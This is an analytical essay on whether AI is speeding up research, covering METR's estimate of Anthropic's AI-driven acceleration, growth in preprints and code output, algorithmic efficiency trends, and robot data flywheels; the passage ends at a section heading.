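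The calculation also rules out the strictest form of the Amdahl example, in which $\sigma$ is zero. If each idea needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, researchers could at most double the number of ideas they finish, and therefore their code output, but Anthropic's code output rose eightfold. Either its researchers have found ways to replace some of the other work with extra code, or they are writing a lot of code that contributes little.

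If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa calculates an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. AI may also write more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. With a middle value of 1.83, the eightfold increase in code shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. If AI code were 1.5 times as long, and half of what remained after correcting for length were useless, the real increase would be 2.7-fold and the simple model would give an uplift of only 1.6.

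In Kwa's favour, Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times the next quarter and 8 times the quarter after. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, and Kwa's impression is that newer models aren't much wordier, so longer code can't easily explain the later growth. He puts the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5, but notes that others at METR disagree. That seems a reasonable central guess, though the evidence is much weaker than the narrow range in the table suggests.

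Research also needs computing power, so a company speeds up less than its researchers do. Kwa uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt suggested, in which the speed of research and development (R&D) is proportional to researcher uplift to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45. An uplift of 2.8 then makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and the 12-fold gain that employees report would make it 3.9 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of 3.5. The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold uplift would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, whereas the formula gives 2.1.

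### METR's estimate for the whole company

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They didn't try the unreleased models.

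By the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate of improvement relative to before October 2025 |
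|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own earlier estimate, with fewer unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The 95% interval looks fairly tight, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and how difficulty varies across tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumption about difficulty, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR's overall range also reflects other internal evidence, and even with that evidence its team did not fully agree.

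Anthropic reported a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got a much higher one by adding newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Three of these finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR could date unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees got access to them, which avoids the distortion from changing release delays.

The scores of Anthropic's internal models keep rising along the steeper line, which makes it hard to maintain that progress jumped once at Mythos Preview and then returned to its old rate. Someone looking only at public models could still see that pattern, the blogger Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The internal scores are the strongest public evidence that Anthropic's acceleration was more than one exceptional model, but they come from a handful of models that were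 trained within a few months of each other and probably share many methods.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or other companies may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did, in which case their scores are the misleading ones. The first explanation would support a figure nearer 1.4, and the second one nearer 1.9. The public can't tell which is right, but Anthropic was slightly behind the industry's trend before Mythos Preview, so at least some of its acceleration may have been catching up.

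METR also warns that the gains may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on messier work could have sped up less. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated. But METR thinks its estimate could also be too low, partly because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months.

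### Why METR credits AI

METR, which had Anthropic's figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept using more compute throughout, but steady growth in compute can't by itself explain why progress became faster. This weakens one of the explanations Todd favoured in the spring, that Mythos Preview was good because it was unusually large. A model's size could still explain a jump in one release, but not a year of faster progress.

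Other possible explanations are that Anthropic hired more researchers, used more chips for experiments or found a particularly good training method. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much was due to AI.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a subjective judgement based on interviews and surveys that seemed consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, METR's confidence about compute, and internal evidence that Anthropic redacted. The benchmark estimate puts progress at 1.9 times the old rate, so AI would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9. Anthropic would then be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and at about 1.7 times if AI were the only source of acceleration.

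That is close to the factor of 1.8 that Kwa's analysis of code output implies. The agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Kwa compares 2026 with a period that began before AI helped programmers much, while METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, when Anthropic's staff already used AI heavily. Kwa's figure also depends on exponents that nobody has measured well.

METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role when progress began to accelerate in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration. If progress has stayed at 1.9 times the old rate, those other causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew. If they haven't faded, progress should be faster now than at the start of the year. The second possibility fits METR's remark about recent growth rates, but one line fitted to a year of noisy scores can't show which is right.

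METR's conclusion contradicted what its staff had expected, according to Zvi, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its conclusion.

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Zvi takes this to mean that there are no clear bottlenecks, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR isn't confident in its view, which changed several times as it received more detailed information. A doubling of the pace doesn't require a loop strength above 1.

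### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public version of METR's report, which was about 100 pages when submitted, leaves out important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers speed up. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish added that the information was commercially sensitive and could amount to a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

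The reason for withholding the evidence is plausible, because a description of what made research faster would be useful to a competitor. But the public then has to rely on METR's judgement for the most important step, the link from AI use to faster progress. The withheld evidence might not settle the question anyway. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to fit it together.

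METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

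In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2, although it thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. An estimate of "roughly 2" would have been much more informative to outsiders worried about acceleration.

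The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace as a warning threshold. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further, saying in a comment quoted by Zvi that Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against this policy.

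### How much research AI can lead

So far, AI has sped up research mostly by assisting people. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's researchers told METR of early signs that AI could soon make important contributions to model training on its own. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on automation. If that trend continues, Claude would lead research inside the company by mid-2027, and near-full automation would be plausible by the end of that year.

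However, the share of research that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster research gets. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only a third faster. The extrapolation also assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than what Claude has already taken over. In the August 2025 study, employees said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, mainly boring or easy-to-check tasks. If Claude has taken over the easiest work first, its share will probably grow more slowly later.

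OpenAI is also trying to automate research. The company says it is making strong progress towards a model that can work as an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it is not evidence for OpenAI's claim.

If later models get much better at research judgement, computing will cause more of the delay in the loop and people less. In the ten-day example, if AI also chose ideas and read results twelve times as fast, each idea would take 3.6 days, including two days waiting for the experiment to run.

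## Whether research output is rising faster

If AI is making research faster, the effect should be visible outside Anthropic, in scientific papers, software and the algorithms behind AI. Counts of papers and code have risen sharply, but measures closer to what people want from research, such as the amount of working software that people use, have risen much less.

### More papers

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science often post their papers on arXiv, a public website, before peer review. The Insider and RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* give the number of papers submitted to arXiv in September of four different years.

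| Month | Submissions | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 7.6 years |
| September 2025 | 26,646 | 2.7 years |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 1.7 years |

Submissions to arXiv are accelerating. Their doubling time has shortened a lot, and the section for AI papers grew more than sixfold in the last two years. Gault (2026) reports that moderators are struggling to keep up. According to The Insider, arXiv attributes this to AI tools removing the practical limit on how many papers one person can prepare. Since 1 October, arXiv has accepted at most two papers a month from each author.

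Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors submits many poor papers. But arXiv's cap on each author's submissions didn't reduce the total. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 submissions in October. Either most of the growth comes from people who write only one or two papers a month, or prolific groups are taking turns submitting, since a paper counts only toward the cap of the co-author who uploads it.

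Preprint counts are also easy to get wrong. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, searched arXiv for theoretical high-energy physics papers by date of latest revision and found 1,192 for December 2025, up 53% from 780 a year earlier. By original submission date, the count had risen 5%, from 815 to 855. Searching by revision date moves revised papers from their original month to a more recent one, which lowers the counts for older months and raises those for recent months. The totals in the table avoid this error because they count papers as they arrive.

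Counting only the papers a conference accepts doesn't solve the problem of quality. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, or 24.5%, about the same share as in earlier years (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). If a conference always accepts about a quarter of submissions, doubling submissions will double the number of accepted papers, whether or not researchers have discovered more.

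### Authors who use language models

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. The researchers built a detector of AI-written text by comparing human-written abstracts with versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They treated an author's first flagged paper as the start of AI use, and compared the author's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of AI use.

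AI use was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60% more on SSRN, which mainly covers social science and law. The increase was 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, but 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of AI's help was with writing in English.

The start dates are a weakness because the detector can flag authors only when they post a paper, so it tends to date the start of their AI use to a productive period. If a researcher finishes three long projects in the same spring that she first tries ChatGPT, it will look as though ChatGPT tripled her output. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation.

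Even taken at face value, these effects are too small to explain the latest surge. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that language models had modified up to 22% of computer-science papers by September 2024. If a fifth of all authors wrote 36% more papers, the total would rise by about 7%, but arXiv's submissions rose by 51% in the year to September 2026. If AI is the main cause, far more authors must now be using it, or newer models must increase each user's output by much more.

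#### Quality and range

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished writing has become a misleading sign of quality. Papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, another AI conference, showed the same reversal. Reviewers can therefore rely less on writing style to judge papers, at a time when they have more to read.

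This doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI assistance isn't simply a marker of lower quality.

Another worry is that AI may narrow the range of topics scientists study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) identified 310,957 papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million natural-science papers published since 1980. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't. To measure the range of topics, the study mapped papers as points, with similar papers close together, and measured how far random batches spread out. Batches of AI papers were 4.6% less spread out than batches of other papers.

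Most of these papers used older machine-learning methods, not language models, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. A slightly narrower range among so few papers can hardly have narrowed science as a whole. The difference in output remained among scientists with similar early careers, but those who took up AI may still have been more ambitious or better funded, which would explain part of the difference.

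*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to test whether trends changed in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The range of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it has been narrowing since 2015, though slightly more slowly in recent years. Biomedical papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, such as those about licences and author contributions.

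The study did find that the number of papers grew faster after 2022 in computer science and physics. An apparent surge in biomedical papers in 2023 probably had another cause, because it followed a slump that the study attributes to the pandemic. The data end in 2025, before the biggest jump in arXiv's submissions, so the "not yet" in the paper's title may already need checking.

### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

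None of these studies measures whether papers change what other scientists do. Park, Leahey and Funk tried to in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), using 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their measure, the CD index, depends on whether later work still cites a paper's sources:

$$CD = \frac{n_F - n_B}{n_F + n_B + n_R}$$

Here $n_F$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_B$ is the number that cite both, and $n_R$ is the number that cite only the references. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete scores near 1, and one that adds to them scores near −1. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field.

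Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that errors in the data cause much of this decline. If a database lacks a paper's reference list, it can't count later papers that cite those references, so $n_B$ and $n_R$ are zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Suppose that correctly recorded papers always average 0.05, but the database lacks the references of 10% of old papers and only 1% of new ones. The average then falls almost 60%, from 0.145 to about 0.06, with no change in science.

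Park and colleagues have answered that the decline persists when they account for such papers. Longer reference lists may explain some of what remains. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the reference section of an average computer-science paper grew from 682 words to 1,261 between 2015 and 2025. When a paper has more references, later papers are more likely to cite one of them, which tends to lower its score even if it is just as original. The decline in the CD index is therefore weak evidence that science has slowed down, and because it came before language models, it isn't evidence about their effect.

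### Proofs written by machines

Mathematics offers a clearer test, because a proof is either valid or not. By 2026, people without advanced training could use AI to solve hard problems and post the results, according to RMF24. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the University of Arkansas cites a paper that correctly solved a long-open problem but was so poorly presented that it was called "basically makeshift". At least some of the new output is therefore real progress.

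Much of the rest still needs checking. One method is formalisation, which means translating a proof into a language that lets a computer verify each step. Someone still has to confirm that the translated statement means the same as the original problem, so mathematicians must trust both the software and the people running it. A new website called Hexagon collects AI-generated "pre-preprints" that await verification. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says he now needs AI tools to pick out the valuable papers from each day's new ones.

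Suppose AI raises the number of claimed proofs from 10 a month to 100, but experts can check only 20. Verified results then double while claims rise tenfold. Buzzard adds that mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true, and that AI is sometimes very bad at explaining it. A theorem that nobody understands is less useful for finding the next one, at least while people do most of the research.

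### From writing code to shipping it

Reviewing has become a bottleneck in software too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output per engineer within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before adding them.

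The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To estimate AI's share, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods put the average gain since adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. But these methods probably count some of AI's effect as unrelated change over time, because use of AI rose steeply across the company in early 2026.

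The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The extra work strained reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring about quality but doesn't capture slower problems such as code that is hard to maintain.

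The gains also became more expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The benefit was 44% in newer projects and 12% in those begun before 2022, where it could have been due to chance.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had them. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

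| Measure | Output with AI, relative to output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Someone who counted commits would say that AI had raised output by 180%, and someone who counted releases would say 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by how poorly code substitutes for the human work of reviewing and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 at each stage, which is low. With that value, and equal weights on code $X$ and human effort $H$, the output of a stage is

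$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If $H$ stays at 1 and code doubles, output rises by 21%. If code becomes unlimited, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are for illustration, but with any weights the gain has a ceiling unless AI also takes over some of the human work.

Even released software may not be useful to anyone. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found that the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. MIT Sloan also reports no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, which may be where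 AI helps most.

Some of the rise in releases came before AI could have caused it. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) finds that packages for the programming language Python created after ChatGPT came out had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for packages from 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 in 2019, probably because developers had started using tools that publish updates automatically.

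### Whether algorithms are improving faster

Algorithmic efficiency is the most relevant output for the AI research loop, and it should grow faster if researchers are finding better methods faster. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates from Ho and colleagues (2024), Whitfill and colleagues (2025), Gundlach and colleagues (2025), and Ho (2026). Some cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, while others cover all of training.

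| Estimate | Covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Whole process | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025, small models | Pretraining | 1.5 times | 21 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025, frontier models | Pretraining | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Ho, 2026 | Whole process | 10 times | 3.6 months |

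The figures of 3, 3.5 and 10 do not establish that efficiency gains have sped up. The first covers less of the process than the other two, and all three depend on different data and assumptions. Showing an acceleration would require applying the same method to several periods.

The difference that Gundlach and colleagues found between small and frontier models also means that some of what looks like faster algorithmic progress may come from buying more chips. Suppose a method from 2020 cuts the computing needed by half for a small model but by 90% for a very large one. As companies build larger models, the measured gain from this method rises from twofold to tenfold, even if nobody has invented anything since 2020.

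The data on training compute are also poor, especially for models released since 2024. Suppose a new model matches one from a year earlier that took 100 units of compute, and outsiders can say only that the new one took between 10 and 40. Efficiency then rose between 2.5-fold and tenfold. An acceleration from threefold to fivefold a year would be a huge change, but outsiders couldn't detect it because both rates fall within that range. METR had better figures for Anthropic, but the company redacted METR's efficiency estimates.

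### Progress per researcher

Progress can also speed up simply because more researchers are hired. To account for this, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, divides the growth rate of some useful quantity in each of several industries by the number of researchers. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so the count reflects spending on equipment as well as people.

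Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is a growth rate of about 35% a year, and it was much the same in 2014 as in 1971. But the research effort behind it had grown 18-fold:

$$\frac{35\%}{1} = 35\% \text{ in 1971}, \qquad \frac{35\%}{18} \approx 1.9\% \text{ in 2014}$$

Each unit of research effort produced about an eighteenth as much growth as before. Research productivity had halved roughly every ten years, even as transistor counts rose steadily.

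AI research may be following the same pattern much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If the number of researchers doubled every year while algorithmic efficiency kept tripling, research productivity in Bloom's sense halved every year. Even if the yearly efficiency gain rose from threefold to tenfold over two years, the growth rate of efficiency would have only slightly more than doubled (ln 10 / ln 3 is about 2.1) while the number of researchers quadrupled, so productivity would still have fallen by almost half.

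These figures are rough, partly because total staff includes people who do no research. Falling productivity doesn't rule out a feedback loop, since productivity might have fallen faster without AI.

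## Robots that learn from their own deployments

Language models learned mostly from text that people had already written. There is no comparable stock of recordings of robots handling objects, so robotics companies hope that working robots will produce one. Yuke Zhu, in *Data Pyramid and Data Flywheel for Robotic Foundation Models*, calls the robotics version of the feedback loop a data flywheel. Whether it speeds up progress depends on how much robots learn from each new recording and how many more recordings better robots generate.

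### From a dropped box to a better robot

Suppose a warehouse robot drops a box because a flap is loose. Its cameras and joint sensors record the accident. Software picks out the recording, and someone marks it as a failure and perhaps shows the robot a better grip. Engineers then retrain the control model and send it to every robot in the fleet. Each stage takes time or money and can fail.

Recording at scale is expensive. Generalist, a robotics company, had to compress dozens of petabytes of recordings and pay for new internet lines to upload them, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Repetition is a worse problem, since a robot that packs the same box all day records nearly the same scene thousands of times.

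Selecting deployment data for training should find the useful moments, such as when the robot got stuck or a person took over. But a filter that keeps only clean successes removes the failures, so the next model never learns how to recover from a mistake.

Labelling takes little human work when a robot can detect whether it succeeded. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that early projects collected data on grasping because a gripper can sense whether it is holding something. But a person or another model has to judge whether a shirt is neatly folded. Corrections take even more work, because someone has to take over by remote control (teleoperation). A system called Sirius-Fleet reduces this work by requesting help only when it predicts a failure. Its requests become rarer as the robots improve, so people do less work, but the robots also get fewer corrections to learn from.

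Retraining seems to be faster than collecting data, at least for Generalist. In November 2025, the company could train on about 60,000 hours of recordings in a day, but it was collecting only a little over 10,000 hours a week, so recording that much took nearly six weeks. New hardware can also make old data less useful. If engineers add a camera to the robot's wrist, none of the earlier recordings show what that camera would have seen. Pooling data from many machines helps only partly. The largest public collection in 2024 had over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, but models trained on it still needed fresh data in each new place.

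Before an update, engineers should compare the new model with the old one on cases that neither has trained on, both at the site where the failure happened and elsewhere. This comparison takes longer as robots get better. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop in success from 99% to 98%, engineers need about 2,300 attempts with each version. Noticing a drop from 99.9% to 99.8% takes ten times as many.

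### Two weeks in a library

*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes one full cycle of the feedback loop. For two weeks, a robot called Scanford photographed shelves of Chinese, Japanese and Korean books in Stanford's East Asia Library. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, read the titles and call numbers. A full inventory takes five librarians about nine months, so the library can do one only every 10 to 15 years.

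Labeling the images took almost no human effort, because the software could check the model's readings against the library's catalogue, which shows which books belong in each section and in what order. The readings matched the catalogue closely enough to keep 5,019 of the 8,232 images. The researchers used these to fine-tune, or further train, an existing model.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After |
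|---|---|---|
| Identifying books on the library's shelves | 32.4% | 71.8% |
| Reading difficult English text in other images | 24.8% | 46.6% |
| Reading difficult Chinese text in other images | 30.8% | 38.0% |

The library test had only 71 images, of which the model got 23 right before training and 51 after. With so few images, the true accuracy after training could easily be ten points higher or lower than the measured 71.8%. The other two gains are smaller but more surprising, because those test images had nothing to do with the library.

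Scanford worked for 40 hours and scanned 2,103 shelves, which librarians estimated would have taken them 18.7 hours. People had to help it 26 times, for less than five minutes each. Twelve of those were on one day when the shelves were unusually short, which may have confused its laser sensor. The help took at most about two hours in total, so the robot still saved most of the 18.7 hours, not counting the work of building it.

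The experiment covers only one turn of the loop, so it doesn't show whether progress accelerates over many turns. Most of the improvement came from the first hour and a half of data, about 1,350 images. Nearly four times as many images added little.

A better model also couldn't have made the next round much more productive. Scanford followed a fixed program along the aisles, so better reading would not have let it photograph more shelves. Better reading could only have raised the share of images that passed the catalogue check from 61% to 100%, giving at most 1.6 times as many usable images per hour. The check also threw out the images that the model misread, which were probably the most useful for training it.

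### Learning to move from experience

Scanford's model became better at reading, but its movements stayed the same. Improving movement is harder because a robot makes thousands of small movements in one attempt, and a label for the whole attempt doesn't show which were mistakes.

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) presents RECAP, a method developed at the company Physical Intelligence for robots to learn from their own deployments. A robot tries a task, and a person records whether it succeeded. In some attempts, an expert takes over to correct a mistake. A model then learns to predict, from any moment in an attempt, how many more steps the robot needs to finish. If it predicts 100 steps and, ten steps later, only 80, the robot has got ten steps further than expected. RECAP marks actions as good if this gain is above a certain threshold, and marks the rest as bad. A separate model,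 which controls the robot, trains on all the recordings with these marks attached. When the robot is working, the software prompts the control model for good actions.

Amin and colleagues tested repeated rounds of this on three tasks.

| Task | New attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | 50% more items folded per hour |
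| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding a T-shirt with the collar up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

On two harder tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the robots more than doubled their successes per hour and failed about half as often. One made espresso for 13 hours, and others assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

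This is the best evidence that robots can learn complicated movements from their own work, but two rounds are too few to show whether the gains grow or shrink. In the box task, output fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. In the laundry task, the first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mostly made the robot faster.

The training method mattered as much as the data. Robots trained on the same laundry recordings with two older methods improved little or became slower. People still had to label attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. The starting model had learned from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, so the robots were refining skills that people had already taught them.

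Newer models may be able to use more of what a fleet records. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions into movements, reports that the successor model π0.7 receives notes about each recording as an extra input. With these notes, lower-quality data improve the model instead of making it worse.

### Ten times the data for half the errors

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) brings together 131 studies of how robot models improve with more data. The error $E$ typically falls as a power of the amount of data $D$, with an average exponent of −0.276. Rounded to −0.3, this is

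$$E \propto D^{-0.3}$$

Halving the error then takes $2^{1/0.3}$, or about ten, times as much data. The 95% interval for the average gives a range of 9 to 19 times.

Both cases in the table start with a fleet that has worked for a year and fails 20% of the time. In one, the fleet stays the same size, and in the other, the total amount of data doubles every year.

| Failure rate | Data needed | Further time with a constant fleet | Further time if data double yearly |
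|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 years | 3.3 years |
| 5% | 102 | 101 years | 6.7 years |
| 2.5% | 1,024 | 1,023 years | 10 years |

With a fleet of constant size, each halving of the error takes about ten times as long as the previous one. If the data double every year, the error halves every 3.3 years, which is steady progress without acceleration.

For the loop to produce acceleration, better robots must attract so many new customers that the data grow faster and faster. Suppose that each 1% fall in error increases the fleet by $\gamma$ percent, and that every robot collects equally useful data. Then

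$$\dot{D} \propto D^{0.3\gamma}$$

This has the same form as Jones's equation for research, with a total elasticity of $0.3\gamma$. The elasticity exceeds 1 only if $\gamma$ is above 3.3, that is, if each halving of the error makes the fleet more than ten times as large.

That could happen for a while when a robot becomes good enough to sell. A company might go from ten trial machines to several thousand as the failure rate falls from 4% to 1%. But this growth would be hard to repeat, because halving the failure rate twice more would require hundreds of thousands of robots. A fleet can also grow because robots become cheaper or investors pay for them. Data would then accumulate faster, but not because of the loop.

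#### New places are worth more than new attempts

The kind of data matters, and the average exponent does not show how much. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports an unusually thorough test, with over 40,000 human demonstrations and 15,000 attempts by real robots. The researchers varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations, and tested the robots in new places with new objects. The tasks included pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its pad.

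Performance kept improving as the researchers added places and objects, but it soon levelled off when they added more demonstrations with the same places and objects. In the largest test, with 16 places and 64 objects, it stopped improving after about 800 of the more than 6,400 available demonstrations.

Robots trained on data from 32 places, each with its own object, succeeded about 90% of the time on four tasks. Four people collected all the data for two of these tasks in one afternoon. In the mouse task, the robot scored 0.93 out of 1, but the researchers predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 combinations of place and object, 37 times as many. The prediction is untested and based on a curve with only six points.

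The precision a task requires also matters. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put a peg in a hole and to stack two blocks. They made the tasks harder by narrowing the gap around the peg and shrinking the base of the blocks.

| Task | Gap or half-width of base | Exponent | Data needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole | 10 mm | −0.72 | 2.6 times |
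| Peg in hole | 4 mm | −0.19 | 38 times |
| Stacking blocks | 10 mm | −0.26 | 14 times |
| Stacking blocks | 4 mm | −0.06 | About 100,000 times |

The last figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it extends a nearly flat line far beyond the data, and each point comes from a single training run. In practice, it means more demonstrations of the same kind hardly help. Xu and colleagues found that each system has a limit to its precision, and that the amount of data required rises steeply as a task approaches that limit. Adding a wrist camera or using demonstrations from a better expert moved the limit. Some improvement in robots will therefore come from better hardware, even where the new hardware makes old recordings less useful.

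### Do deployments compound?

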